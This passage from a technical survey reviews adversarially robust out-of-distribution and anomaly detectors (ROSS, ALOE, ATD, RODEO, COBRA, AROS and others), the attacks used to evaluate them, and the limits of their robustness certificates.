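The main attacks did not target ROSS. They followed the gradient of the base score at the image without noise, while ROSS takes the median score over noisy copies about 5.5 away in l2 distance, three times further than the attack can move the image. The comparison for fDBD is therefore uneven, because the 17.9% comes from an attack on the score the detector uses, while the 58.8% comes from an attack on the base score rather than the median that ROSS uses.

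Stoica and colleagues argue that the base score gives the more precise gradient and averaging gradients over noise helps only when σ is at least 0.5. They tested this with an adaptive attack on ROSS that used expectation over transformation, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. AUROC was about 3 points higher than under the ordinary attack, which they take as evidence that the ordinary attack is stronger.

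However, doing worse with more information is one of the signs of a weak attack listed earlier. Five copies give a rough estimate of the gradient, and the test did not cover the budget of 8/255 used for the headline result. Stoica and colleagues also found that black-box attacks could not reliably defeat ROSS at budgets up to 8/255, but they give no AUROC for these attacks.

### Are scores steadier around normal inputs?

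ROSS favours inputs whose scores stay steady under noise, on the assumption that noise changes the scores of anomalies more than those of normal inputs. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar assumption. Its method, PRO, takes several gradient steps to lower an input's confidence score and reports the lowest value it finds. If the scores of anomalies fall further than those of normal inputs, the two become easier to separate.

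With unaltered CIFAR-10 images as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, PRO reduced the FPR95 of GEN from 58.8% to 37.4% on an ordinary network, and from 60.0% to 29.6% on a network trained to resist attacks. Chen, Yeh and colleagues suggest that such training makes the scores of normal images more stable but not those of anomalies, which are absent from the training data. But PRO gives little protection against evasion. When Stoica and colleagues attacked it at 8/255, it raised the AUROC of GEN only from 3.5% to 10.5%.

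The spread of the noisy scores is a direct test of the assumption. Stoica and colleagues used the spread alone as a score, counting a small spread as normal. If normal inputs had steadier scores, the AUROC would be above 50%. All the results below use GEN without an attack.

| Normal data | Spread alone | Median alone | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.45% | 83.73% | 84.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.35% | 69.85% | 69.83% |
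| ImageNet | 38.44% | 84.18% | 84.21% |

The assumption holds on CIFAR-10 but fails on the other two datasets, where the anomalies usually have the steadier scores. On ImageNet, the spread had an AUROC of about 49% for near-OOD images and only 28% for pictures of textures. Stoica and colleagues suggest that some far-OOD images get uniformly low confidence. Noise can't lower these scores much further, so they look steady.

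Because ROSS gives the bonus only to inputs that already score above T, the reversal does little harm. The spread adds almost nothing on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10, the benefit depends on the base score. With the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's raw outputs, ROSS lowered AUROC from 87.5% to 84.4%. Stoica and colleagues do not report attacks on a detector that uses only the median, so the spread's contribution under attack is unknown.

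GOOD trains a network to keep its confidence flat around anomalies, so a steady score from that network would be a poor sign of normality.

### Cheaper certificates with average-case guarantees

A certificate from random smoothing can require running the network thousands of times for every input. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose to replace most of these runs with a proxy rule that approves an input if the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a cut-off. The guarantee then holds only on average over inputs. At most a chosen share α of future inputs (5% in most of their tests) will be approved even though the attacker has changed their label.

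The cut-off is set by running the compute-intensive certificate on a few hundred clean, unlabelled images. Only images that fail this certificate can lead to a false approval, so the cut-off is the least strict one at which the proxy rarely approves a noisy copy of such an image. An attack can raise this approval rate, so the smoothing bound lowers the permitted rate from 5% to 2.7% for α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and an l2 budget of 0.14.

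On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images at this budget, using 2,000 runs per image. The proxy approved 56.1% using 51 runs per image, 50 of which determined the label. Its observed rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Using the proxy first and the full certificate only for the images it rejected raised the share approved or certified to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

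The proxy saves much less computation as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.5, it approved 29.0% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 54.7%. At 0.75, the permitted rate falls to about 0.08%, which is too low to establish with 500 calibration images. A more compute-intensive calibration, with up to 20,000 noisy copies per image, made that budget reachable for a vision transformer.

These certificates protect a classifier's labels. Adapting them to a normality score would require more than changing the output, because the guarantee assumes that each altered input started as a clean input from the same source as the calibration images. An evasion attack starts from an anomaly, so calibration on normal data gives no protection against it. A guarantee against attacks that cause false alarms seems more plausible, because those attacks start from normal inputs.

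An average-case guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't choose which inputs to alter. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed α for particular classes or regions of the data. A fraudster can try many transactions and submit the kind that passes, and an average error rate of 5% doesn't limit how often that kind gets through.

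## Adversarial training and other methods without a guarantee

Most robust detectors for photographs rely on adversarial training, which attacks the training examples and trains the network to score the altered versions correctly. It gives no certificate, so every AUROC measured under attack in this section is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC.

### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point an attacker can reach from each example:

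minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(x + δ, y; θ)

Here y is the correct label. PGD searches for the worst δ, usually in about ten steps, and the network then trains on the altered example. If the loss becomes low everywhere within ε of an example, the score must be fairly flat there.

Adversarial training is weaker than a Lipschitz bound because PGD can fail to find the worst perturbation δ, and the objective does not limit how steep the score is away from the training examples.

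### Why anomalies need attacking too

Suppose a network learns from the normal pump reading (0, 1) with a training budget of 1. It has to accept every reading up to (0, 2), but it could start flagging only at (0, 3.9). The faulty reading (0, 4) would then be accepted after a move of 0.1. Adding the faulty reading to the training data doesn't shift the boundary, because the network already flags that reading. Adding attacked versions of it forces the network to flag everything down to (0, 3).

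Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, tested these options on image classifiers. Their method, ALOE, attacks normal images to make the classifier mislabel them, and unrelated images to make it confident. It then trains the network to label the attacked normal images correctly and to give every class the same probability on the attacked unrelated images. The unrelated images come from a large collection of small web photographs.

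The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, averaged over six OOD datasets. The score is the highest class probability, and the attack changes both normal images and anomalies by up to 1/255 in l∞.

| Normal images in training | Unrelated images in training | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Attacked | None | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Attacked | Unaltered | 97.8% | 78.4% |
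| Attacked (ALOE) | Attacked | 98.3% | 91.3% |

Attacking the unrelated images during training improves performance under attack by 13 points without reducing it on clean data. ALOE's FPR95 under attack was still 54%, with an attack budget of only one colour step.

Attacking the two kinds of training example can also have opposing effects. In a two-dimensional experiment, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking the normal points widened the accepted region, while attacking the anomalies narrowed it. The region narrowed only on the sides where the training data contained anomalies, so the result depends on the choice of training anomalies.

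### From ALOE to ATD

Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained ALOE and other defences at a budget of 8/255, attacked them at the same budget, and computed Mahalanobis scores on the trained networks. In the table, CIFAR-10 is the normal data, and HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy.

| Network | Score | No attack | Anomalies attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
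| Adversarially trained classifier | Mahalanobis | 77.1% | 52.7% | 23.2% |
| HAT | Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 58.6% | 36.9% |
| ALOE | Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 47.9% | 13.2% |
| ALOE | Highest class probability | 84.3% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | Discriminator output | 94.3% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

ALOE trains against attacks on the class probabilities, and its benefit did not carry over to a distance computed on the same network. On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with 26.4% for the Mahalanobis score and 12.7% for the class probability when both sides were attacked.

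The last row shows Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own detector, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). It takes features from a pretrained HAT network and passes them to a discriminator, a small network that separates normal features from anomalous ones. The discriminator trains on attacked normal images, attacked photographs of food, and artificial features from a generator trained to fool it. ATD does not attack the artificial features, because they are already made to fool the discriminator and attacking them made the results worse.

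Most of ATD's robustness comes from the feature extractor. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, AUROC fell from 69.3% to 51.1% if the discriminator had ordinary training, and to 2.9% if an ordinary network replaced the HAT feature extractor. Adversarially training the discriminator lowered AUROC on clean data by only 0.4 points.

### The same distance on two feature extractors

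Mirzaei and colleagues tested the extractor's role more directly in January 2025. Their detector, ZARND, sums the distances from an image's features to the k nearest normal features. Its extractor is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so the detector needs no further training. They compared a normally trained extractor with an adversarially trained one, and attacked the summed distance with 100 steps of PGD on both normal images and anomalies.

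| Normal data | l∞ budget | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, PGD | Robust, no attack | Robust, PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| MNIST | 4/255 | 96.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 74.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Head scans | 2/255 | 90.9% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 80.1% | 75.6% |

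The scoring rule is the same in every column, so the weakness must lie mainly in the extractor. This agrees with the earlier result that the mean of the k distances has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a tiny pixel change can reverse the ranking only if the extractor turns it into a large feature change. Replacing the distance with a Gaussian mixture model made little difference on CIFAR-10, where AUROC under PGD was again 0.0% on ordinary features and 62.7% on robust ones.

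Robust features lowered performance on clean CIFAR-10 images by 4.2 points but improved it on clean MNIST. They also do not fully protect against attacks, as the AUROC under attack on MVTec-AD was 30.1%, well below chance. This may be because ImageNet training does not teach the network to distinguish small manufacturing defects.

The figures also fell under a stronger attack. In their paper on industrial images, Mirzaei and colleagues retested ZARND using an attack with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. AUROC dropped to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and MNIST digits as the anomalies, it fell from 61.7% to 30.4%. The first attack had evidently missed many changes to the images that would have caused detection errors.

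### RODEO

ALOE and ATD need unrelated images to stand in for anomalies. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) argues that these images should lie close to the normal data and in many directions from it.

Their argument uses Gaussian data, and a one-dimensional case shows how it works. Normal values are centred on 0 and real anomalies on 4, both with standard deviation 1. A classifier trained on normal values and substitute anomalies centred on 4 puts its boundary halfway, at 2. An attacker who can shift each value by up to 0.5 then gets 6.7% of real anomalies accepted as normal. If the substitutes are centred on 6, the boundary moves to 3 and 31% are accepted, and if they are centred on 8, 69% are accepted. Diversity among the substitutes matters because a boundary learned from substitutes on one side of the normal values gives no protection against anomalies on the other.

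RODEO makes suitable images from the normal ones:

1. It looks up words close in meaning to the normal class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of faults, such as "broken screw".
2. It adds noise to a normal image and removes it with a diffusion model, steering the result towards one of these descriptions. The steering uses CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text.
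3. It discards any result that still matches the original class too well.
4. It adversarially trains a classifier with one extra class for the generated images. The output for that class is the anomaly score.

RODEO thus needs large pretrained models and a text label for the normal data, and its score is not a distance. The next table compares RODEO's generated images with plain ImageNet images as the substitutes, using the same adversarial training. The attack is 1,000-step PGD on both sides, at 8/255 for the first two datasets and 2/255 for the others.

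| Normal data | ImageNet substitutes, no attack | ImageNet substitutes, attacked | RODEO, no attack | RODEO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 69.3% | 87.4% | 70.2% |
| MNIST | 90.0% | 42.8% | 99.4% | 94.6% |
| Head scans | 61.8% | 1.3% | 87.3% | 68.6% |
| MVTec-AD | 64.6% | 0.0% | 61.5% | 14.9% |

The elaborate generation gains less than a point on CIFAR-10, presumably because ImageNet photographs already resemble the normal data, but it gains much more on digits and medical scans. Over eleven datasets, RODEO averaged 83.7% on clean images and 63.5% under attack. The best ordinary detector in the comparison averaged about six points more on clean images (90.1%) but only 3.7% under attack.

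### Spurious negative pairs

RODEO's weakest result is on MVTec-AD, where anomalies are small defects. COBRA, the detector in Mirzaei and colleagues' paper on industrial images, makes substitute anomalies by damaging normal photographs. It cuts out and pastes patches, shuffles pieces, rotates or blurs the picture, and repeats this until a separate model rates the result as less likely than 95% of normal images.

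COBRA then trains its features with a contrastive loss. The standard version takes two lightly altered views of each image, pulls their features together and pushes all other images in the batch away. It therefore pushes two intact screws apart as though one were defective. Mirzaei and colleagues call these spurious negative pairs, and argue that they distract adversarial training from widening the gap between normal and damaged images. COBRA adds a term that pushes each image away from its own damaged version:

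loss = −log [ (exp(s⁺/t) − exp(s⁻/t)) / Σ exp(s/t) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two views, s⁻ is the similarity to the damaged version, and t is a constant. The sum still covers every pair in the batch, so COBRA counteracts the spurious pairs without removing them. The printed formula is undefined when s⁻ exceeds s⁺, because it then takes the logarithm of a negative number.

COBRA's normality score is the highest similarity between the test image and any normal training image, so it is a nearest-neighbour score based on angle. On MVTec-AD, when both normal and anomalous test images were attacked with 1,000 steps of PGD at 2/255, COBRA's AUROC was 75.1%, compared with 30.1% for ZARND. Its clean AUROC was 89.1%, about ten points below that of the best ordinary detector, which fell to 6.1% under attack. Across ten other datasets, removing adversarial training raised COBRA's average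 clean AUROC from 84.1% to 90.7%.

Most of the improvement comes from the damaged images. AUROC on MVTec-AD under attack was 10.8% without any substitute anomalies and 70.8% with cut-and-paste damage alone. The loss also matters, since the standard contrastive loss reached 58.7% and COBRA's version 68.2%, which a further classification term raised to 75.1%. A supervised contrastive loss, which normally treats images from the same group as similar and so avoids spurious pairs, reached only 60.5%. Explicitly pushing images away from their damaged versions may therefore help more than reducing spurious pairs.

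Some of COBRA's AUROC figures under attack cannot be worst cases. AUROC rose under attack from 60.7% to 84.9% on photographs of carpet and from 92.8% to 96.4% on MNIST. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a worst-case attack never raises AUROC. Either the attack moved some scores in the wrong direction or the table contains errors, and other results from the same attack may also be too high.

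### AROS

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2025) try to undo the attacker's change after it reaches the features. To build their detector, AROS, they first adversarially train a classifier on the normal images and keep its feature extractor. They then fit a Gaussian to each class's features and draw unlikely points from these Gaussians as substitute anomalies, so they need no unrelated images.

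Each feature vector z then becomes the starting point of a differential equation,

dz/dt = h(z)

where a small network learns h. The equation runs until time 5, and a final layer turns the end point into a probability that the input is anomalous. Training encourages normal features and substitute anomalies to be stable equilibria, which are points where h is zero and to which nearby points return. If an attack moves a feature vector slightly away from its equilibrium, the equation should carry it back.

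Mirzaei and Mathis's 2024 preprint compares AROS with the earlier methods at 8/255, using 1,000 steps of PGD with ten random starts on both sides. CIFAR-10 is the normal data and CIFAR-100 supplies the anomalies, which makes the test harder than those averaged over many datasets above.

| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, no attack | FPR95, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 38.6% | 89.2% |
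| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 42.9% | 81.3% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 39.3% | 45.2% |

A version of AutoAttack adapted to detectors lowered AROS to 78.9%, and a stronger adaptive variant lowered it to 76.4%. With ImageNet as the normal data and textures as the anomalies, AUROC fell from 78.3% to 69.2% at 4/255. Adversarially training the extractor appears to reduce clean AUROC only slightly. On CIFAR-10, replacing it with an ordinary extractor raised clean AUROC from 88.2% to 90.1%.

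Stable dynamics also seem to make distance scores more robust. On the same pair of datasets, the attacked AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 4.3% with an ordinary classifier, 25.6% with an adversarially trained one and 57.7% with SODEF, an earlier classifier built on a stable differential equation. Without an attack, the AUROCs were 88.5%, 81.4% and 75.4%.

### Does the stability theorem bound the score?

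AROS relies on theorems showing that an equilibrium is stable if the Jacobian of h at that point, the matrix of its partial derivatives, has only eigenvalues with negative real parts. Points that start close enough to such an equilibrium return to it, but the theorems do not give the distance within which this holds.

A one-dimensional equation shows why this matters:

dz/dt = z − z³

The equation has stable equilibria at +1 and −1, which can represent normal inputs and anomalies respectively. The slope at both is −2, so the theorem applies to both. If an attacker pushes an anomaly's feature from −1 to −0.1, it ends at −0.998 by time 5, and the detector still flags it. If the attacker pushes it to +0.1, it ends at +0.998 and passes. Over the same time, the equation shrinks a small disturbance near −1 by a factor of about 22,000 but stretches one near 0 by about 148.

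A certificate would need two numbers that the stability theorems do not provide. One is the distance from the anomaly's feature to the edge of the region that flows back to −1. The other is a Lipschitz constant for the feature extractor, which is needed because the attacker changes pixels. With a distance of 1 and a constant of 20, the certified radius would be 0.05.

AROS does not enforce the conditions of the theorems either. Its loss penalties encourage stability at the training features but do not ensure it there or at a new anomaly. One penalty sums a condition over all rows of the Jacobian, so some rows can violate it while others compensate. Another has the wrong sign in both the preprint and the published version. The sufficient condition that Mirzaei and Mathis cite requires the diagonal entries of the Jacobian to be negative, but the penalty exp(−sum of the diagonal entries) shrinks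 as those entries increase. This may be a misprint that does not affect the code. Either way, the theorem motivates the training but does not bound the score under a finite perturbation.

The evidence for AROS's robustness therefore comes from attacks, and one result raises doubts about them. With an ordinary feature extractor, AROS kept an AUROC of 56.7% at 8/255, whereas ZARND's distance on ordinary features dropped to 0.0% at half that budget. AROS's differential equation takes only the features as input, so it cannot detect an anomaly if an attacker has made its features nearly identical to those of a normal image. The gap may partly reflect that the two tests used different networks and that reversing a ranking is easier than matching features exactly. But strongly contracting dynamics also make the score's gradient tiny near an equilibrium, which could prevent PGD from finding attacks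 that would succeed.

AutoAttack normally includes a random search that needs no gradient, so its similar result is some evidence against this explanation. In a more direct test, the attacker would ignore the differential equation while moving an anomaly's features towards those of a chosen normal image, then run the complete detector on the result.

### Who supplied the evidence

Mirzaei is the first author of the papers on ZARND, RODEO, COBRA and AROS. Rohban co-authored the first three and the ATD paper. All the results above for these five detectors come from those papers, so overlapping groups of authors were testing their own methods. A mistake in a shared attack procedure could affect several of these results.

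The comparison tables show signs of copying errors. In the AROS preprint, ALOE and ATD each have identical clean and attacked AUROCs on two OOD datasets whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is the normal data. In the RODEO paper, ALOE has AUROCs of 97.8% clean and 5.0% attacked on CIFAR-10, while ATOM, the detector trained on attacked outliers only, has 82.7% and 24.4%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had measured almost the reverse, with 84.3% and 28.7% for ALOE and 98.3% and 6.7% for ATOM, so the two rows may be swapped in the RODEO paper.

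Independent groups have tested ALOE and ATD. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ALOE with a perturbation budget eight times the original and found that it performed worse than chance. Li and colleagues' test of ATD, described earlier, used only a tenth as many gradient steps as the original test, so it adds little.

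## When a valid guarantee does not protect the detector

A detector with a valid certificate can still miss anomalies. The certificate limits how far the score can move when the input changes, but it doesn't show that the original score is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier's certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A wrong prediction therefore stays wrong throughout the certified region.

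### Distances that miss the meaning

An extreme case is a score that equals 1 for every input, with a threshold of 0. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, so no attack can change a decision, but the detector accepts every anomaly.

More realistic scores fail when distance does not reflect the difference between harmless and dangerous inputs. Suppose the pump runs safely with a first reading of up to 4, while a second reading above 1.2 means a cracked bearing. The signed distance to the disc of radius 2 is −2 for the harmless pair (4, 0) and +0.5 for the dangerous pair (0, 1.5), so the detector flags the harmless pair and accepts the dangerous one. The certificates are still correct, because no change smaller than 2 makes the detector accept the harmless pair and no change smaller than 0.5 makes it flag the dangerous one.

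Images have the same problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an l2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird easy to recognise. A detector guaranteed to accept every change of this size to the goldfinch photograph must therefore also accept the pineapple.

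An invariance adversarial example is an input changed slightly in a way that alters its meaning but not the model's answer. One attack on MNIST digits found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. Other examples were made by hand. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

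| l∞ budget | Success rate, automated | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the tested classifiers had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the images altered within that budget, it agreed with human labels on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The separation test described earlier would not have predicted the successes at 0.3, because it compares only images already in the dataset.

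For a one-class detector, the main danger comes from certificates against false alarms. If the digit 3 is the normal class, a guarantee that the detector accepts every image within distance 0.4 of a 3 can also cover an image that people read as a 5. A certificate against evasion can cause the opposite error by requiring the detector to keep flagging an input that has become harmless.

These experiments tested classifiers on simple digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models withstood such large changes. The certificates for photographs in the earlier sections cover l2 changes well below 1, far smaller than the change needed to turn a goldfinch into a pineapple. The problem will matter more for photographs if certified radii grow.

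A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed inputs with the same meaning closer together than inputs with different meanings, a detector could sort every new input correctly by checking whether it was closer to one stored normal input or one stored anomaly. Training has not solved the problem either. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at that time improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to ordinary attacks.

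### Do feature distances answer the wrong question?

The usual alternative to pixel distance is distance between learned features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a feature distance shows whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from another source. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the anomalies. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', an example of feature collapse, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

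They separated two causes of error in larger networks. The first is that normal and OOD features may be indistinguishable. To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on features from both groups, which a real detector could not do, and counted its remaining error as irreducible. With ImageNet as the normal data and similar photographs of other classes as the anomalies, this error was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 network.

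The second cause is that useful features may be hidden among irrelevant ones. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the anomalies, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Defenders of feature distances can reply that "irreducible" is too strong a word for the first error, because a curved boundary might separate features that a linear classifier cannot. They can add that a detector can still be useful despite an error of 5%. The example with dogs may result more from narrow training than from the use of distance, and Li, Lu and colleagues themselves accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 features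 detect OOD images well and that simply fine-tuning such networks on the normal data makes detection worse.

As a replacement, Li, Lu and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This requires assumptions about that distribution, and someone building a detector from only normal data has little basis for choosing them.

Good features don't make a score robust. Khan and Krawczyk's defect detector used DINOv2 features but did much worse than chance under attack.

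To check for a mismatch between distance and meaning, a tester can make small changes that alter an input's meaning and large changes that don't, ask someone who knows the domain to label the results, and compare the labels with the scores. The tester should also count the anomalies that the detector accepts as normal without any alteration. These have no certified radius, so an average radius over certified anomalies leaves them out, but certified AUROC includes them.

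### Anomalies that the test did not include

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) defines robust OOD detection as giving the right answer for every change of size at most ε to a given input. An attacker who chooses the starting input can avoid this limit.

The pump's signed-distance detector flags the faulty readings (0, 4) and (5, 0), with certified radii of 2 and 3. If a different fault produces the reading (1, 1), the detector accepts it unaltered because its signed distance is +0.59. The certificates for the first two readings remain valid, but they don't apply to the third.

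Tramèr and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from their definition as "trivial" because the attacker only has to find an input the model already gets wrong. Excluding it makes sense when studying small changes, but a fraudster has no reason to keep changes small. In the earlier Gaussian example, 4.6% of unaltered anomalies passed at the FPR95 threshold. An attacker who can generate fifty independent anomalies and test them on a copy of the detector has about a 90% chance of finding one that passes.

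A certified AUROC applies only to the mixture of anomalies in the test set. For example, GOOD's certified AUROC on MNIST was far lower against handwritten letters than against pictures of clothing. An average over both would have hidden the weakness against letters, which an attacker would choose to exploit.

Training on substitute anomalies has a related limit. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on two normal classes, keyboards and porcupines, with a third output for anomalies that used cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network detected bottles and cans as anomalies but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the normal classes. Detectors such as ALOE and RODEO also train on substitutes, so their results may not hold for anomalies that resemble the normal data in a new way.

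Li, Lu and colleagues found that several confidence scores, with ImageNet as the normal data, did about as well as chance on pictures of striped textures. An attacker who can submit any picture could try striped textures first.

When an attacker can start from any input, protecting the detector requires knowing that nothing in the region it accepts is harmful. A builder can check this directly when the input is two pump readings, but not when it is a photograph. The lower bound of a bi-Lipschitz feature extractor also applies to new kinds of anomaly, but it does not protect against a harmful input close to the normal data.

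A useful check is to leave out one kind of anomaly while building the detector, test on that kind, and repeat this for every kind available. The worst result is more informative than the average. A tester can also start from random inputs, change them without limit to raise their scores, and look at what the detector accepts, as Béthune and colleagues did on MNIST.

### Differences between the proof and the running program

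A proof about one function says little about a program that computes another. The differences often arise in the calculation of L.

Power iteration estimates the largest singular value of a weight matrix W by repeatedly multiplying a vector by WᵀW, scaling it to length 1, and measuring how much W stretches it. W stretches no unit vector by more than its largest singular value, so the estimate is never too high, but it can be too low. The matrix that sends (a, b) to (3a, b) has a largest singular value of 3. If the starting direction is (0.01, 1), the estimate is 1.03 after one step, 2.04 after two and 2.98 after three. A certificate based on the first estimate would give a radius almost three times too large.

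Gram iteration approaches the true spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix with the product of the matrix and its transpose, then takes the square root of the sum of squared entries and undoes the growth caused by the multiplications. For the same matrix, one step gives an upper bound of 3.009.

Convolutions cause a different error. A common shortcut flattens the convolution's kernel into a matrix and uses the largest singular value of that matrix as the layer's Lipschitz constant. For a 3×3 kernel filled with ones, this value is 3. But on an image where every value is 1, the convolution outputs 9 everywhere except at the edges, so the true Lipschitz constant is close to 9 for a large image. If the same error occurred in ten layers, the product of their constants would be too small by a factor of about 59,000.

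Preprocessing can also make a certificate misleading. Suppose a fraud detector takes the natural logarithm of each payment before scoring it, and its certificate covers changes of up to 1 in the logarithm. Adding €2 to a €1,000 payment changes the logarithm by only 0.002, but adding €2 to a €1 payment changes it by 1.1, which the certificate does not cover. A radius stated in euros therefore has to account for the smallest payments, where the logarithm is steepest.

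The best-documented failure involves software for certifying classifiers. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) presents its deterministic guarantee as an advantage over random smoothing, which allows a small share of false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found errors in the accompanying code, which they describe in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). In an ordinary MNIST network, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This barely affects the network's true Lipschitz constant, but the code calculated a far smaller value.

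At an l2 budget of 1.58, the software reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that budget for 8,682 of the certified images. A separate error made the code certify, at any budget, every input for which the network's outputs were all equal. An attacker could find such inputs by following the gradient.

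Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier and proving its code correct. Their proof assumed that the network uses exact real numbers, but computers round them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

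Murray found that the effect was tiny for three normally trained networks. In single precision, false certificates appeared at l2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. An attack restricted to ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3. In half precision, which saves memory, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009.

Rounding becomes more dangerous if an attacker supplies the network. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. Single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can erase smaller differences. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images at a radius of 0.3. An attack showed that 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to networks for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 led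 to false certificates for at least 2.5% and 7.9% of certified images, respectively.

Distance scores can lose small differences in the same way. To compute many distances quickly, software often expands ‖a − b‖² into ‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖². If two vectors of length 1,000 are 0.1 apart, each squared length is a million but the squared distance is only 0.01, which single-precision arithmetic may compute as zero.

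A builder can allow for rounding by bounding its effect. If rounding changes any computed score by at most r, the certified radius of an anomaly becomes

(τ − s(x) − 2r) / L

where s(x) is the computed score. The factor of 2 covers rounding at both the original and the altered input. The bound r has to hold for every input within the radius, and Murray's method calculates such a bound for classifiers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) instead proposes calculating certificates with interval arithmetic, which returns a range that contains the exact result. Its own attack had found an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image.

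The methods of Tobler et al. and Murray cover dense networks, not the convolutional networks used in many image detectors. The most direct check for any detector is to attack the finished program inside its certified radius, since one successful attack refutes the certificate. The attack should start from the raw file and use the same preprocessing and numerical precision as the deployed detector.

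### Thresholds and reference data that change

A certificate depends on the threshold and on any stored data used to calculate the score. If the operator of the pump's nearest-neighbour detector lowers the threshold from −1 to −2 to reduce false alarms, the certified radius of the faulty reading (0, 4) falls from 2 to 1.

Adding stored data can remove the protection. Suppose the threshold stays at −1 and the detector stores every reading it accepts. An attacker submits (0, 2), which the detector accepts and stores because it is 1 from the normal reading (0, 1). The attacker then submits (0, 3), which also passes because it is 1 from (0, 2). Now the faulty reading (0, 4) passes unaltered. The certificate was valid for the original four readings, but the detector now uses others too.

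*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, July 2026), a single-author preprint, studies detectors that update themselves in this way. Some add the most normal-looking inputs to a collection of normal examples, while others add the most anomalous-looking inputs to a collection of anomalies. The study used stored features from 96 combinations of networks and datasets, covering images, text and documents.

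A detector that collects supposed anomalies can become less accurate even without an attacker. It adds a fixed share of every batch to its collection, so it adds normal inputs when a batch contains no anomalies. Similar normal inputs then look more anomalous, and the detector adds more of them. When anomalies arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the inputs, the collection became more than 90% normal. AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 points compared with the same detector without updates. Detectors that collected normal examples lost 2.6 points.

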